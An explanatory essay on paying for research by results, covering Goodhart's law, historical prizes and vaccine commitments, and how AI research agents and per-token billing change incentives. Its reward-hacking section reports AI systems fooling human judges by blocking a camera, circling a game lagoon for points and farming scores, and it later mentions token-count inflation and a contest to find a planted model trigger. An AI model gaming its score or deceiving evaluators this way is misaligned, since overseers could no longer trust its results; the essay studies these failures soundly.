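# Paying for results in AI-driven research, and how the measure can replace the goal

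## What it means to pay for a research result

Outcome-based payment is due only once someone has achieved a stated result. Effort-based payment covers the work itself (hours, equipment, computing time), and the funder owes it even if the work produces nothing useful. Research funding combines the two. The US federal government spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a dozen ways it distributes this money, including grants, contracts, tax credits, prizes and promises to top up the price of a future product.

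Economists call the party that pays the principal and the party that does the work the agent. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does: how hard it is, how it is going, whether anyone is really trying. Moral hazard is the agent's freedom to act against the principal's interest where the principal cannot see. A funder who pays by the hour has to worry about it constantly. A funder who pays only for results can worry less about the hours, but has to be able to recognise a result when one arrives. (Confusingly, computer scientists also use "agent" for an AI program that acts on its own over many steps. Such a program can do the work of an agent in the economists' sense too.)

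### The four parts of a payment

Suppose a charitable foundation wants a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed, so that factories can make a certain chemical with less energy. A factory trial would take months and cost millions, but a laboratory test takes an afternoon. A technician puts a gram of the catalyst in a small reactor, runs the reaction for one hour on pure ingredients, and measures the yield, which is the amount of product as a share of the maximum possible. The foundation therefore promises $1 million to the first team whose catalyst reaches a yield of 80 percent in that test.

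Any outcome-based payment, including the catalyst prize, has four parts. The *goal* is what the funder wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the funder wants a catalyst that works in a factory for years, on impure ingredients, at a price the plant can afford. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal and triggers payment, which here is the one-hour laboratory yield. The *verifier* is the person, jury, test or program that decides whether a team has achieved the result. For this prize, an independent laboratory runs the test on each entry. The *payment rule* sets how much money goes to whom, and when. The first team to exceed an 80 percent yield receives $1 million.

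A funder who confuses the proxy, the rule and the verifier will look for faults in the wrong place. The foundation could keep its proxy and change only the rule, paying for the best yield by a deadline instead of the first yield above a threshold. It could also keep the proxy and the rule and change only the verifier, for instance by letting teams report their own yields. That would be much worse, even though payment would still depend on yield.

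A verifier can also fail when the proxy is sensible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp objects. People judged which video clips looked closer to success. The clips came from a single camera, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. It was sensible to ask whether the hand was holding the object, but the judges couldn't tell from that angle. A common defence for the verifier is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that the researcher did not see during the work. For example, the foundation might run the winning catalyst on a batch of ingredients whose composition it had kept secret.

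One reason to pay for a proxy rather than the goal itself is that the terms of payment have to hold up in a dispute. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is specific enough for a grant, with a universal vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus, which is closer to what a prize needs. If the terms are vague, the funder can always claim that the researcher fell short and keep the money, and researchers who foresee this will put in less effort. So researchers also want a number in the contract, but for some goals nobody has a good measure. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who knows that AI systems pose safety risks but cannot specify what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for it.

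### Who bears the cost of failure

Funders often speak of push and pull. Push funding pays before the work; pull funding promises payment for a result. Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, reduce the difference to a few symbols. A team would spend *c* on a project and has a probability *p* of succeeding. The funder pays *R* to every team that enters and a further *x* to a team that succeeds. The team's expected gain is then

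*R* + *p* × *x* − *c*

and it takes part if that figure is at least zero. If the project fails, the funder has lost *R* and the team has lost *c* − *R*. Suppose a catalyst team would spend $200,000 and has a one-in-four chance of winning the $1 million. With no money up front it expects to gain $50,000 on average, and three times out of four it ends up $200,000 poorer. With a $200,000 grant and no prize it risks nothing, and it would join even if it thought its own idea hopeless.

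The common forms of payment differ mainly in where they place that loss.

| Form | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort-based** | | |
| Salary | Time in the job | The employer |
| Grant | An approved proposal | The funder |
| Hourly fee | Hours worked | The client |
| Price per token | Text that an AI model reads and writes | Whoever orders the work |
| **Outcome-based** | | |
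| Inducement prize | Being first, or best, to meet an announced criterion | Every entrant who does not win |
| Advance market commitment | Sales of a new product that meets a specification | The developer |
| Milestone payment | Completion of each agreed stage | The funder for stages already paid for, the researcher for the unfinished one |
| Success fee | A result agreed with one client | The contractor |
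| Royalty | Sales or use of the finished invention | The inventor, who also loses if nobody buys |
| Award after the fact | A later judgement that past work was valuable | The researcher, who had no promise to rely on |

AI companies commonly bill by the number of tokens a model handles, where a token is a word or part of one. Like an hourly fee, this charges for the work whether or not it produces a result. The amounts can be small. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an AI program searched for better statistical models, typically over 50 to 200 rounds. The experiments generated about 70 million tokens in all, and three months of a $100 subscription would have covered a repeat of the ones that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

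An inducement prize is a sum announced in advance for whoever first, or best, meets a stated criterion. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. In its Grand Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA paid $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a set desert course, so entrants were judged against each other. Challenge Works, which runs such competitions, reports that teams invested more than $100 million in pursuit of the Ansari prize. The sponsor paid only for the winning result, and the entrants covered all other costs, including those of failed attempts. Challenge Works says they did so willingly because many wanted the seal of quality more than the cash.

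An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a specification. The best-known one set aside $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of pneumococcal vaccines. Because the subsidy is paid on sales, a developer has to find buyers as well as meet the specification, which gives the funder a second check that a prize lacks. Milestone payments sit between push and pull. When NASA wanted private companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station, it paid them fixed sums for completing predefined stages, and SpaceX was among the firms that could enter on those terms. The drawback is that every stage needs its own proxy.

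The two families of funding overlap. A scientist on a grant gets the money whatever the result, but would like another grant in three years, and Clancy and colleagues point out that this expectation creates some of the same incentive as an outcome payment. The renewal committee will judge the first grant by what it produced, probably by something countable, so effort-based funding can also have the problem of proxies.

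### Goodhart's law

The standard name for that problem, Goodhart's law, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

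Goodhart presented the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the host, the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists as the first reference to it. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and is plainly surprised that people took it seriously.

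The version of the law most people know is more recent and comes from the study of universities. In *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin (1996) rendered the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about audits of British higher education in *'Improving ratings'*, reworded it into the now familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

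Goodhart's and Strathern's wordings are not quite equivalent. Goodhart's describes a relationship between two quantities, which suits the catalyst case rather well. Suppose that materials with a high laboratory yield have usually done well in factories too. That observed regularity is the foundation's whole reason for trusting the test, but it came from chemists who did not stand to win a million dollars from the result. Strathern's wording drops the second quantity and is easier to remember, but it can leave the impression that measures simply get worse with use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats "Goodhart's law" as a label for several distinct failures, and neither wording explains why a proxy and a goal separate.

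Goodhart also remarks that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the number. Similarly, a foundation that has publicized a prize would like to have a winner, so the person who verifies the result should not be the person who publicized the prize.

### Gaming, reward hacking and honest failure

Gaming is raising the proxy, or getting paid, without advancing the goal as intended. Four imaginary catalyst teams show how it differs from honest failure. The Alloy team tries a promising metal mixture, reaches 60 percent, and is not paid. The Oxide team reaches 85 percent with a sound material and is paid, but the material later clogs in the factory because of a sulphur impurity that nobody had considered. Both are honest failures, although the foundation paid for one of them. The other two teams are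 gaming. The Coating team finds that its material performs very well for seventy minutes and then crumbles. Since the test lasts only sixty minutes, the team stops worrying about durability and tunes the material for the hour. The Software team alters the instrument's records.

Coating and Software are examples of gaming, but Oxide is not. Oxide's catalyst was no more useful to the factory than theirs, so the distinction depends on why the number rose, not on the outcome alone. Oxide's yield rose because the material was good at the reaction, which the foundation wanted, while Coating's rose because the test was short.

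Reward hacking is when an AI system games the score that its developers train it, or tell it, to raise. In the notation of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the system does well on a proxy reward r̂ and poorly on the true reward r\*. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed and the system follows it exactly, as Coating did. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the system bypass the task, as Software did.

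One example of a flawed rule comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained an AI system by rewarding it for points, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, and never finished the race, but the system scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

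The program need not have meant to cheat. Dharna and colleagues make this point about another game, NetHack, in which players must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Success is so rare that a system rewarded only for it would learn nothing, so developers commonly train on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring entries stayed near the entrance killing monsters. The programs had no information indicating that this was unwelcome. The absence of malice is little comfort to a funder, who can't appeal to a program's professional honour as they can with some human researchers. Dharna and colleagues list research among the activities where success is too rare to train on.

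### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out the steps of research in a loop. A well-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pattern, in which the agent proposes and makes a change to a piece of code, runs the experiment for a fixed number of minutes and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise restores the old version. It then logs the result and starts again with the log in view. Other systems do more, such as The AI Scientist, which also searches the literature, writes a paper and reviews it (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026).

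The loop works best on an outcome-gradable problem, a research problem on which progress can be scored automatically, because it needs a score at every round without waiting for a person. The score is a proxy, and the autoresearch loop uses it alone to choose what to keep. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that an agent cannot learn from the score which direction deserves attention next, and that without intervention such loops tend to settle into small refinements of whatever is currently best. The AI Scientist runs only computer experiments, so an agent looking for catalysts would need either an automated chemistry laboratory or a simulation that predicts the yield. The simulation would be a stand-in for the foundation's laboratory test, which was already a stand-in for the factory.

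## The case for paying by result, and its record

Economists usually treat the choice between grants, prizes and patents as depending on what each party knows. The classic comparison is Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983). *Prizes vs Patents*, an overview of the work that followed, draws from it the lesson that the best mechanism depends on what the sponsor knows. A sponsor who knows which team can solve a problem, and can watch that team work, has little reason to offer a prize because it can hire the team directly.

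Few sponsors are so well informed. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, divide what sponsors don't know into hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action, such as how hard a grantee works, creates moral hazard. Hidden information is what the researcher knows about the project and the funder does not, above all how good it is. Payment by result addresses both. Nobody needs to supervise a team that is paid only if its catalyst works, and a team that privately thinks its idea is poor has a reason not to take part.

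In *Pay researchers for results, not plans*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2022) argues from the applicant's side. Domingos calls grant proposals "largely speculative fiction", since nobody knows what they will be researching in five years, and says that many researchers propose work they have already done but not yet published. Domingos would have funders pay for science the way people pay for a car, on delivery. Funding agencies would keep a list of approved journals and pay for each paper that appears in one. Half the money would go to the paper's authors and half to the works they cite, divided as the authors choose. Each cited work would pass half of its share to its own references, and so on back. The cited works would therefore keep 1/4 of the money between them and the generation before that 1/8, and a discovery that everyone builds on would earn money for decades. Domingos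 admits that publication is a biased and incomplete gauge of impact, but thinks it better than a panel's opinion of a plan.

### Ten teams and one prize

Hidden information can cost a funder a lot of money. Suppose ten teams could each spend $1 million on a problem. One team knows it has a 60 percent chance of solving it, and the other nine know they each have a 5 percent chance. The funder cannot tell the teams apart, because all ten write confident proposals.

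If the funder gives a grant to a team at random, the chance of success is

(0.60 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.105

or 10.5 percent, so on average the funder spends about $9.5 million for each success. Now suppose the funder offers a $3 million prize instead. The strong team expects to gain 0.60 × $3 million − $1 million, which is $800,000, and enters. A weak team expects 0.05 × $3 million − $1 million, a loss of $850,000, and does not. The funder pays $3 million if the strong team succeeds and nothing if it fails.

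| What the funder does | Chance of a solution | Average spending | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to one team at random | 10.5% | $1 million | $9.5 million |
| Grants to all ten teams | 75% | $10 million | $13.4 million |
| Grant to the strong team, if the funder could identify it | 60% | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| Prize of $3 million | 60% | $1.8 million | $3 million |

The funder pays nothing for any single failure, but the prize has to be large enough to make up for the risk of failing, so on average the funder pays for failures anyway. The prize saves money through selection, because it gets the strong team to identify itself when the funder could not have picked it out. The difference between $3 million and $1.7 million is what the funder pays to have that team identified.

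The comparison is also biased towards the prize because it assumes the grantmaker chooses at random, and real grantmakers do better. If *q* is the probability that the grantmaker picks the strong team, the chance of success is 0.05 + 0.55*q*, and the grant costs less per solution than the $3 million prize once *q* passes about 52 percent. The case for the prize therefore depends on how poor the funder's judgement is. Delaney accepts this in *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 essay on when to use push and pull funding, writing that if the eventual winner is predictable, the funder should "just fund the obvious choice in advance".

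The funder also has to choose the size of the prize without knowing that the strong team has a 60 percent chance of success. If the prize is below about $1.7 million, the strong team stays out too. If it is far above $3 million, the funder overpays, and at $20 million even a 5 percent chance would begin to justify spending a million dollars on an attempt. Whether the prize keeps weak teams out also depends on the cost of entry. If an attempt cost $10,000, as it might when an AI system does the work, all ten teams would enter.

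A prize can also reach people whom no grantmaker would have considered. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review of the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes an analysis of 166 scientific challenges posted on a website with more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers did better when the problem was further from their own field. A grant panel would have trouble choosing these people because their track record is in a different field.

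Prizes could also save grantmakers' time, which is scarce in AI safety. The field has money to spend, but perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assess grants in it. In 2025 three investigators at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, evaluated more than $140 million of technical AI safety grants. A prize spares grantmakers from reading proposals, but somebody still has to write the terms, publicise the competition and test the entries. Kudymowa and colleagues quote Jim English, who wrote a book about cultural prizes, as saying that a prize worth $50,000 could cost $500,000 a year to run. A prize therefore saves labour only if checking a solution is much easier than judging a plan.

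### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the strong team has a million dollars. If it does not, it needs an investor, and an investor who wanted $1.5 million back on average would have to take five-sixths of the prize. The team might still accept that deal. But the prize has then moved the selection problem from the funder to the investor, who faces the same ten confident proposals. To an investor who cannot tell them apart, a $1 million stake in a random team is worth at most 10.5 percent of $3 million, or $315,000.

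Domingos expects universities and venture capitalists to provide the money. One reader replied that researchers would switch from pleasing reviewers to pleasing investors, and would write pitches instead of proposals. That seems right, although investors, unlike most grant panels, lose their own money when they choose badly. Carnehl and colleagues list the lack of finance as the first and most straightforward reason to prefer grants. Grants pay for laboratories and the training of young scientists, and they let a funder direct money to places that have little of it.

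Risk aversion is a separate problem that affects even teams with enough money. The strong team loses its $1 million four times out of ten. A founder with $1.2 million in the bank might sensibly refuse that gamble, even though it is worth $800,000 on average. One failure matters little to a foundation that backs a hundred such projects. The prize therefore shifts risk from the party best able to bear it to the party least able to. Raising the prize compensates the founder but gives up some of the saving that justified the prize.

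Two strong teams are enough to cause duplicated work. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of success, independently of the other, and that if both succeed each is equally likely to be first. Each then wins 42 percent of the time and expects a profit of $260,000, so both enter. The second team's $1 million adds only 24 percentage points to the chance of a solution, raising it from 60 to 84 percent. The funder still pays $3 million for a solution, but the teams together have spent $2 million. Whether this is waste depends on the problem, and the funder may want both teams if they try different approaches. Kudymowa and colleagues review an analysis of about 10,000 software contests, which found that a larger field made each contestant try less hard but raised the chance of an exceptionally good answer. On the most uncertain problems, a larger field improved results overall.

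Delaney points out that a prize also discourages teams from sharing early results, useful tools and failed approaches, so they repeat work that others have already finished. Racing can lower quality too. In structural biology, scientists compete for the credit of being first to publish a molecule's shape, without a cash prize. Carnehl and colleagues cite work finding that the projects in this field that promised the most recognition were finished faster and were worse.

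The last difficulty is that the funder may not pay what it promised. Once the strong team has spent its million dollars solving the problem, any payment is better than none if nobody else wants the solution. A funder who is free to bargain could then get the solution for $500,000, and a team that foresees this will never start. The economist Michael Kremer applied the argument to vaccines for poor countries. After a company has paid to develop a vaccine, the governments and charities that buy it can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will work on something else. An advance market commitment is meant to prevent this by fixing the terms in a contract before the company spends anything.

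The fear has a long history. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, quarrelled with the authorities about the conditions of the prize, and received a partial payment in 1773.

Paying by result assumes that someone can define success in advance. Nobody can do that for much basic research, and Carnehl and colleagues argue that an upfront grant is then a better incentive than a prize for a vaguely stated goal. They also report finding no formal economic analysis that compares grants with the other instruments. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that no general ranking is possible, because funding mechanisms can only be compared within a specific creative environment. The historical record is therefore a better guide than the theory, though it offers less evidence than the enthusiasm for prizes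 would suggest.

### Two British societies

The best statistical evidence comes from prizes for farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 and announced its prizes for new implements a year ahead. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches a century of the society's records, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, against more than 900,000 British patents.

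From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule. Inventors are unlikely to have had their good ideas on the same schedule, so a rise in patents in the prize years is probably an effect of the prizes, rather than a result of the Society picking areas where invention was already lively. Brunt and colleagues found that during the rotation an additional medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12 to 16 percent more. Doubling the prize money added less than 1 percent. Among patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention was worth something, an additional medal was associated with an 18 percent rise.

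These results are encouraging but rest on only 17 years of data. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents, although prizes attracted more entries. They found no sign that inventors had merely switched from other kinds of machinery. They could not rule out that inventors had held back finished ideas until a prize was offered for their kind of machinery, or had patented things they would otherwise have kept secret.

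The cash awards were also very small, averaging about a third of the price of one winning machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the Society's mark of approval instead, which helped sell machines. The shows are therefore good evidence for publicity and credible testing, but rather weak evidence for large cash prizes.

The testing was credible. Engineers tried the reapers on working farms at harvest time, and one engineer invented an instrument to measure the pull that each plough needed. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick had entered one of the machines, and won the following year with an improved version. The trials were expensive, costing around £2,000 a year in the 1870s, when the typical prize was some tens of pounds. Established manufacturers disliked the trials. One complained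 in 1856 that somebody would always be looking for improvements, and "there is no knowing where will be the end to it".

In 1852 the Society offered £1,000 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, records no winner. An unclaimed prize costs the sponsor little, which supporters count as a virtue, but the sponsor also doesn't get the invention it wanted.

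An older London body, the Royal Society of Arts, had a much worse experience. Khan (2017) examined several thousand of its awards between 1750 and 1850 in *Prestige and Profit*. From 1754 to 1782 the Society advertised 5,932 premiums and paid out about a third as many. It probably counted on paying only a fraction of them, because in the early 1760s the premiums on its annual list were worth an average of £12,862, while its income was £4,083.

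The Society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable generally took the patent, and the Society got the rest. Economists call this adverse selection. The reverse happens in the ten-team example, where the prize draws in the strong team and keeps the weak ones out. The Society lost the strong inventors because patents were a better option for them. In 1760 it offered a premium for a method of catching rats. Several people applied, but none told the committee enough to earn it, since the sum was too small to make a rat-catcher give up his trade secret. Few of the famous inventors of the industrial revolution are among the Society's winners. In 1795 it was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after spinning was mechanised.

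The Society was also poor at verifying results. It made an award for a red dye, found that the method did not work, offered the premium again, and in 1764 made a second award for a method that also disappointed. The Society's historian, Henry Trueman Wood, later called its efforts "quite futile". *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* (Khan, 2014) reports something similar from nineteenth-century competitions, where prizes went disproportionately to people from privileged classes and bore no relation to an invention's commercial success.

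Kudymowa and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that it counts against modern prizes, since winners today can usually keep their patents. A prize then adds to the market reward instead of competing with it. Khan objects to that too, arguing that it pays people twice. Both would use prizes mainly where the market reward is missing, as with medicines for tropical diseases.

### Spacecraft and driverless vehicles

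Much of the modern enthusiasm for prizes comes from the Ansari XPRIZE, whose entrants spent about ten times the $10 million on offer. Supporters call this leverage. The figures are uncertain. In one estimate that Kudymowa and colleagues collected, entrants spent 40 times the prize money for the Ansari XPRIZE and 50 times for DARPA's driverless vehicle race. Kudymowa and colleagues themselves guess that entrants spend between 2 and 10 times the value of a large prize, and they warn that unsuccessful prizes are studied less.

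It is also unclear whether leverage is good. A sponsor may get $100 million of work for $10 million, but the entrants paid the other $90 million, some of it for duplicated work. Khan regards this as the sponsor free-riding on the losers. Kudymowa and colleagues answer that losers learn things and can sometimes sell what they have built. That is fair, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

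DARPA's first race, in 2004, offered $1 million for a 142-mile desert course, and no vehicle finished. The agency then offered $2 million for a second race. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. Leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later founded Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo.

This is probably the most persuasive success among the modern prizes, and it has some systematic evidence behind it as well as anecdote. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a doctoral study by Sigurdson, who compared scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not, following more than 1,600 in all. Over the next ten years, the participants' number of different co-authors per year rose by 31 percent relative to the others. They also published more often with people from other disciplines.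 So the race built a community, which mattered more to the field than the winning vehicle. This does not show that driverless cars arrived sooner, and Sigurdson found no rigorous quantitative study of whether any large modern prize had sped up innovation beyond the immediate solution.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE, by contrast, had no winner. Google put up $30 million, most of it for the first private team to land a vehicle on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The competition ran for ten years and ended in 2018 without a landing. Khan says that Google got ten years of free publicity, and insights from the competitors, without having to pay the winner's purse. Paying by result worked in the narrow sense that Google did not pay for a landing that never happened, but the entrants bore the loss. One of them, the Israeli team SpaceIL, kept going after the competition ended, and its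 lander crashed on the Moon in 2019.

### The vaccine commitment

The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is by far the largest experiment in this group. Donors paid extra for early doses, and manufacturers agreed in return to keep supplying poor countries at $2 to $3.50 a dose, a small fraction of the price in rich countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. The vaccines have saved an estimated total of about 700,000 lives.

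That figure measures the effect of the vaccines. How much of it was due to the commitment depends on how soon the same children would have been vaccinated otherwise, which is disputed. Kremer and others had proposed such commitments to encourage the development of new vaccines for diseases like malaria, where a developer could expect no profitable market. But a pneumococcal vaccine already existed when the donors signed. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, the pilot was about building the capacity to supply a vaccine, and nobody has yet tested such a commitment as a way to encourage research. Critics also complained about shortages of doses and the small number of manufacturers. One estimate put the cost at $4,722 for each child saved, which is poor value compared with other vaccine programmes, although most people would still think it a bargain.

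The commitment is good evidence that manufacturers will build factories in response to a credible promise to buy. Its lesson for research funders is limited, because building a factory for a known vaccine is much less risky than discovering one, and the ten-team problem, where nobody knows who can succeed, hardly arises.

### Film ratings and burnt scrolls

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software did. The proxy was the root-mean-square error. For each of *n* ratings, one takes the difference between the predicted and the actual number of stars, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root:

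error = √( (1/*n*) × Σ (predicted − actual)² )

Netflix's software had an error of about 0.95 stars, and a winner had to reduce that to roughly 0.86. The company kept secret the ratings that decided the contest, which made the competition a fair held-out test. In 2009 a team formed from three others reached the target with an ensemble, a blend of hundreds of separate prediction models.

Netflix never used the winning blend because it concluded that the additional accuracy did not justify the engineering work of running it for millions of customers. Its business had also changed, since it now streamed films and could see what people watched and when they stopped. The winners had done what the rules required, but the last few hundredths of a star did little to help customers find films they would enjoy, which was the goal. Netflix did adopt two of the methods behind an intermediate prize it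 had paid in 2007, which had delivered most of the useful improvement with much less complexity.

Intermediate prizes were central to the Vesuvius Challenge's design. In 2023 the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, with other donors, offered more than $1 million to people who could read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal. Contestants worked from X-ray scans. Researchers had recovered one or two blotchy characters when the challenge began, and nine months later they had 15 columns of text and more than 2,000 characters.

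The organisers expected a single grand prize to make contestants secretive, so they paid smaller sums along the way for tools and discoveries that the contestants published for everyone to use. These payments reduced the secrecy and also eased the shortage of money. Luke Farritor, a student who shared the grand prize, had earlier won an award for finding the first letters, and he spent it on the computers that trained the winning model.

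The organisers decided against prizes for tracing each layer of rolled papyrus through the scans, which is slow work and takes a long time to learn. A prize for the amount traced would have rewarded carelessness, and nobody could yet judge quality, because the software for finding ink did not work. So the organisers hired three people to do the tracing and published the results. The contest also depended on two decades of research by the computer scientist Brent Seales and colleagues. They had used ordinary university and government funding to scan the scrolls and show that the ink was detectable. The contest achieved a great deal in nine months with a million dollars, but it came after a lot of push funding and would probably have achieved little without it.

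### Proposals to buy AI safety

In 2026 several writers proposed paying for AI safety research in these ways. Their immediate reason was that people who have grown rich from AI companies may soon give the field enough money to fund far more work than its few grantmakers can assess.

Delaney adds an argument from investment returns. If a donor's savings are growing very fast, paying a prize years from now is better than paying a grant today, and Delaney thinks this could more than double what the money buys. A reader pointed out that the funder gains from waiting only if its money grows faster than the team's. In the ten-team example, suppose that money doubles in a year. The funder can set aside $1.5 million now to pay a $3 million prize next year. But the strong team could also invest its $1 million and have $2 million by then, while the prize is worth only $1.8 million to it on average,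 so it doesn't compete.

Whether a prize suits a given part of AI safety depends mostly on whether anyone can check the result. Delaney's favourite candidate is hardware for verifying how a data centre uses its chips. One such device would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify such a device in detail, and a funder could promise to buy a fixed number. Delaney considers AI policy a poor fit, because judging a policy idea is harder than coming up with one.

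Research on the AI models themselves falls in between. Delaney suggests a contest in which a weak model supervises a strong one that researchers have deliberately made untrustworthy. To win, a team's supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the strong model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a $50,000 competition to find a hidden trigger they had planted in a model. Delaney doubts that anybody can write adequate technical criteria for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, to be paid when a diverse panel of researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem, but prefers smaller awards because progress will probably come in increments.

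Other proposals are bolder. In one, experts would draw up a long list of outcomes and put a price on each, and investors would then finance teams to pursue them. An outcome might be a given reduction in the risk that someone steals an AI model, as judged by independent forecasters. Other proposals include a prize of $100 million or more on the XPRIZE model, and a standing supply of bounties between $50,000 and $500,000 for specific deliverables, such as reproducing a paper's central claim.

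The pricing idea would suit a donor with billions to spend and few staff. But the list has to describe exactly what the donor wants, because the profit-seeking teams it hopes to attract would, as its supporters acknowledge, do precisely what the contract specified and then leave. One sceptic replied that many problems in alignment have no reliable measure of success, and that where one does exist, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem without a prize. Supporters answer that some problems fall in between, with a goal that is easy to state but that nobody knows how to reach. Their best example is mathematical proof that a piece of software behaves as intended, though few such cases have been identified so far.

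A reader of Delaney's essay proposed awarding prizes without criteria. Ten successive annual juries would consider each of ten years, and each decision would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year under review, for a total of $1 billion. There is some evidence that awards after the fact change what scientists do. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study of 405 scientific prizes in which prizewinning topics went on to gain 40 percent more publications and 37 percent more new researchers than similar topics that had not won. But that effect is on people who join a field after seeing it honoured. A team deciding in 2027 whether to spend its own $1 million would have to guess what juries as late as 2037 will admire, and find someone willing to lend it money on the basis of that guess.

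## What changes when an AI does the research

A research team that uses AI usually has two contracts. A funder may pay the team, perhaps with a prize, and the team pays an AI company to use a model, usually by the token. The team is the agent in the first contract and the principal in the second, where it knows much less than the company about how the model produced its work. The team owes for the tokens even if it wins nothing, so a prize does not by itself give the AI company any stake in the result.

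### What a price per token pays for

A customer who pays by the token cannot watch the work, so the seller can increase its profit without improving the answer. It can run a cheaper model than the customer expects, let the model work longer than the problem needs, or report more tokens than the model produced.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. If the provider pays an agreed rate per token, the seller earns more on every request it quietly sends to a cheaper model. The provider is likely to put a poor summary down to chance, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next anyway.

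An honest provider may still do more computation than is worthwhile for the user, if it earns more that way. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two competing providers and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The better provider has a quick mode that is right 70 percent of the time and a slow mode that is right 90 percent of the time. The quick mode costs it $0.25 a question and the slow mode $1, and it charges its costs plus 25 percent. After paying, the user is about $1.09 better off with the quick mode and only $0.55 better off with the slow one. But the provider makes 6 cents on a quick answer and 25 cents on a slow one, so it runs the slow mode. Competition does not correct this, because the rival's best offer would leave the user only about $0.38 better off. In experiments with open models, Artola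 Velasco and colleagues found that paying for computation made such a market up to 19 percent inefficient.

Customers cannot easily tell whether extra work was useful. In one common technique, the provider runs the model many times on the same question and takes a majority vote. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a provider can add unneeded runs and charge for them.

A provider can also overstate the token count itself. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. The user sees only the words, so the provider could claim that the model had used more, shorter tokens. The problem is much bigger when a model writes long reasoning that the user never sees. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods for auditing token counts. In the most permissive setting, a provider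 could inflate the hidden reasoning by 1,469 percent on average without detection, which would turn an honest $100 bill into about $1,569. Even when the user could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 51 percent.

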